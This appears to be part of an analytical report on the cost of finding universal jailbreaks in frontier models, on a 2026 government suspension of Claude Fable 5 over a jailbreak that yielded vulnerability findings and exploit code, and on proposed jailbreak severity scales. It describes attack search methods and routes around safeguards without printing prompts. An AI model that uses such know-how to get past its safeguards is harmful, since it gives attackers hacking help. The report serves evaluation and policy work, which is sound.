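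The $14,200 figure appears to be a common cut-off rather than a separate estimate for each model. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, even though the cost of an attempt varies by model. The team also priced a second attacker who skips the first test and runs every candidate on 103 requests. This attacker should pay far more for each failure, but the cut-off is still $14,200.

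The choice of attacker therefore affects how large the gap between models looks. The prices for Grok 4.5 are about 70 to 140 times lower than the cut-off if the attacker screens candidates, and 15 to 20 times lower, at $719 to $954, if the attacker doesn't. The ranking is more dependable than the ratio, because Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest when the researchers varied the method's other settings.

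An attacker with less money than the cut-off could still succeed, because the cut-off is a limit on the average cost and some attackers will be luckier than average. If the true average were exactly $14,200 and every dollar had the same chance of success, an attacker with $1,000 would have about a 7% chance.

All these prices cover only what the attacker pays to query the model, not the time needed to build FAR.AI's toolkit or the red-teamer's years of experience. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without the toolkit, the figures are useful only for comparing models. An attacker starting from scratch could spend far more than $58 on Grok 4.5, but would end up with tools that also work on other models.

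### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in the OpenAI models that passed FAR.AI's test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find the one for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including requests spread over several turns while the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

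The results for GPT-5.6 Sol conflict even more sharply. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, quoting OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with the model), reports that AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks reportedly kept working during long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making the model less capable. Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, gives a similar account. Both reports are second-hand, and Penligent is a security vendor with an interest in the subject.

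These accounts could be accurate without contradicting FAR.AI's result. FAR.AI wrote all 1,500 attacks in advance. It deliberately excluded methods that revise an attack based on the model's responses, although it considers them particularly effective against the best-defended models. AISI's experts could develop new attacks for the model they were testing. In Franco's tests on Claude models, adaptive attacks also did far better than fixed templates.

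The two teams also tested different versions of the model on different tasks. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, and OpenAI says it reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July through the paid service for programmers. FAR.AI scored text answers in a chat, while AISI's jailbreaks also had to keep working through long sessions in which the model used tools.

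The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the search method as well as the model. Let C(M, S) be the average cost of finding one in system M with method S. Attackers can choose their method, so the relevant cost is the smallest C(M, S) among the methods they are able to use. FAR.AI's result implies that C is probably above $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol with a random search through its pool of techniques. If an expert can find a universal jailbreak in the same model in eight hours and charges a hypothetical $200 an hour, C is $1,600 for that method. Both figures can be right, but the second is a better estimate of what a well-connected attacker would pay.

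Finding a universal jailbreak is stronger evidence about its cost than failing to find one. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for $58 each, so anyone with the same tools can probably find one for about that much or less. It failed to find one for Claude Fable 5, but another method might still do so cheaply. FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard, meaning that a model that fails has weak safeguards but a model that passes may still have a serious gap.

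In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues class it among the methods that cost substantially more to run than their own fixed attacks. Anyone whose estimate relied on how long earlier human testers had needed would have had to revise it after the announcement.

Comparisons are most useful when one team attacks several models with the same method, because the team's skill and tools then affect every model alike. By that standard, FAR.AI's ranking of the four companies is good evidence about cheap, fixed attacks on the versions available in July 2026, but later versions need their own tests. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, which seemed more vulnerable than Fable 5 to simple rewording in Franco's study, so the cost measured for Fable 5 may not apply to it.

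## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak rating scales

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, testers attacked it for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, a US government order took the model offline because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow and close to harmless. The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, and first Anthropic and then an industry group proposed scales for doing so.

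### From launch to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep that ability from the public, and Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

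Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also said to have discussed the matter with US officials, though his concerns were about frontier models in general. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

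The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. CNAS points out that the US had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

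Nationality is an odd criterion for containing a jailbreak, because the jailbreak works equally well for US citizens. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the order would have left the technique available to every US citizen with an account.

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on Fable 5 four days later, and the model returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users had complained about excessive blocking even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

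When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so a user whose request is blocked may still get this help from Opus 4.8.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government published little about its reasoning. Its letter to Anthropic gave no specifics, and the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing the jailbreak down.

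There is still a reasonable case for the government's concern. The safeguards were meant to keep the public from using an unusually capable hacking tool, and someone got past them within days. The output included exploit code, and Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Officials had seen the technique find a few simple flaws, but they could not know what it would find in better-protected software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains.

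Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to look through a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

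This is good evidence that those outputs gave attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because finding flaws that a small model can also find doesn't show how much of a large model's ability the jailbreak unlocked. A better test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and count how many Fable 5 finds with the technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

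Anthropic's description of the jailbreak also changed. On 12 June, Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had been used to identify a few known, minor vulnerabilities, and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June, it acknowledged the exploit code but put the jailbreak in a milder category, "minor", along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then. It now divided jailbreaks into three categories: minor ones, which only unblock requests in the safety margin; narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones.

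The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

### Narrow or expensive

Anthropic aimed to ensure that any jailbreak of Fable 5 was either narrow or took a lot of resources to produce, and to use monitoring to detect and shut down those that succeeded. To make the monitoring possible, it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. Anthropic had never promised that nobody would jailbreak the model, and its approach accepts some jailbreaks while trying to rule out universal ones that take few resources to find.

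By this standard, Amazon's discovery was to be expected. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. Part of this argument has theoretical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A rule against releasing any model that someone can jailbreak would therefore ban every model. But the proof shows only that successful prompts exist, not how hard they are to find or how much harm they would do.

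A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, which is the weak point of the narrow-or-expensive standard. If the jailbreak reveals one serious flaw in software that runs on millions of machines, an attacker may not need anything else. Anthropic's own draft rating scale allows reviewers to raise a jailbreak's severity because of a single output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had all taken part in thousands of hours of red-teaming, and none had found a universal jailbreak. This was evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it could not settle the dispute, because the government was worried about a jailbreak that didn't have to be universal. Nobody claimed that Amazon had found a universal one.

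CNAS, citing Fable 5's model card (Anthropic's technical description of the model), reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours. Within days, AISI had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, so AISI's result is compatible with Anthropic's claim, but it shows that skilled testers made progress quickly.

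The 3,000 hours of testing gave limited reassurance, even about universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, and 1,000 of them could match that total in one evening by spending three hours each.

The suspension is one example of how institutions can react when someone discovers an attack. The decision didn't depend on how often the model failed in ordinary use, and Anthropic defended the model by citing red-teaming hours and the abilities of other models rather than a failure rate. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, but the public had had access to the model for only three days. Because of the suspension, nobody can observe whether attackers would have done serious damage with the technique or ignored it.

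### Anthropic's draft scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The levels run from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

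Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output or help that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Output that mixes good answers with many wrong ones scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart. If the gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

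Breadth is close to what other researchers call universality. It measures how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

The third axis, ease of weaponization, measures how easily and reliably an attacker who already knows the technique can use it. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores high, while one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. The axis concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so a jailbreak can be easy for a beginner at prompting to use and still offer an expert hacker nothing new.

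Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Techniques that are public, or so easy to find that they might as well be, get the full score. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level for techniques that people can find with standard red-team effort. A technique scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If a reporter posts a confidential technique online, its score rises from zero to the maximum, even though the model hasn't changed.

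Under these rules, a jailbreak that is easy to find but known only to a trusted reporter qualifies for both the full score and zero. Ease of discovery should probably decide the score, because secrecy gives little protection when others can easily find the jailbreak too.

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer can't fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses. Mitchell reports two of Anthropic's examples: a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and help with a basic database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

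Another example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. A jailbreak's severity rating rises when the jailbreak itself is published but falls when the information it reveals becomes public.

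Amazon's bypass would be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, because weaker models produced the same results. Anthropic drafted the scale right after making that argument, and the scale's stop rule turns it into policy. An official who believed the technique could unlock more of Mythos 5's abilities would have given it a higher first score and might have reached a very different level. The scale would have made the disagreement easier to locate, but the two sides would still have needed to agree on which vulnerabilities to test.

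### One jailbreak before and after publication

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose six member firms include Amazon and Anthropic. In November 2026, it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical.

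The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. The top score for scope requires the technique to work, without a specific redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. FAR.AI and Anthropic instead test universality by counting how many requests in a domain a jailbreak gets a model to answer. For deployment, a score of zero means an expert has to guide the model throughout, and a score of three means a novice can carry out an automated attack with little effort.

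Ease of discovery is zero if an attacker needs special access, specialised infrastructure or a lot of money for queries, and three if anyone can look the technique up. The score is a rough measure of how easy a technique is to discover until it is published, after which it measures how easy it is to get a copy.

A hypothetical jailbreak gives full access to the model's hacking abilities across unrelated kinds of attack. Using it takes some skill. Its finder spent a large sum searching for it, then posted it on a public forum.

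| Score (0 to 3) | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 7 | 10 |

Both columns have the same model, safeguards and jailbreak text. If the finder also posted a program that automated the attack, ease of deployment could rise to 3 and the total to 12. The final rating may not change in proportion to the total, because capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for it.

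If each point multiplies the risk by the same factor f, three extra points multiply it by f³. With f = 2, publication makes the jailbreak eight times as dangerous. In the earlier model of 500 searchers, publication raised the expected number of successful misuses almost 500-fold, and three points would match that only if f were about 8. A framework that treats all its points alike could therefore understate the effect of publication.

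This also explains why both scales need a special rule for capability gain. When the factors are multiplied, a jailbreak with zero capability gain has zero risk however widely it has spread, whereas adding them would still give it points for being widely known.

### What the scales leave out

Neither of these scales has an axis for transfer. An older one, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, scores it directly:

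score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F),

where V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of models, R is the share of subjects it works on and F is the average fidelity of the answers. 0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95. If it affected only one company and one model, it would score 5.05. The formula has no term for publication, so posting the jailbreak online would leave the score unchanged.

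CNAS proposes four axes for rating jailbreaks, without a formula, for the government's own use. One axis, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Another, diffusion, distinguishes publishing a technique, which readers still have to turn into an attack, from publishing a finished prompt.

| | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS | 0DIN |
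|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the help to an attacker | capability gain | capability gain | unlocks | – |
| Range of requests | breadth | capability scope | universality | share of subjects |
| Effort to use it | ease of weaponization | ease of deployment | – | – |
| How easily others can get it | discoverability | ease of discovery | diffusion | – |
| Length of task | – | – | depth | – |
| Other models affected | – | – | – | share of companies and models |

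Leaving out transfer may underrate jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because Anthropic and the Forum both measure capability gain against what attackers can already get elsewhere. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak for knocking a website offline, which adds little if black-market services or less protected language models already offer the same thing. This baseline makes sense for measuring the extra risk from one model, but if other companies' models have the same kind of jailbreak, each company could point to the others and give its own case a low score. An industry-wide scale would have to measure the gain against what attackers could do if every company fixed the jailbreak.

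Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, criticised Anthropic's proposal by drawing on software security's experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies used those ratings to decide which flaws to fix first. A federal directive has since replaced that approach, because a CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. Jailbreak scores have a similar gap, because the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

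The newsletter also argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will struggle to gain credibility. It favours an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in the outcome. The criticism is still fair, and it applies equally to the Forum's framework, since the Forum's members develop many of the leading models.

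According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum describes version 1.0 as an initial release and plans to test it on different jailbreaks. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

Software security also has the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that the system can give organisations the same risk coverage as CVSS for an eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of which rated jailbreaks people later used, and how often. The Fable 5 data that Anthropic keeps for 30 days could supply some of those records.
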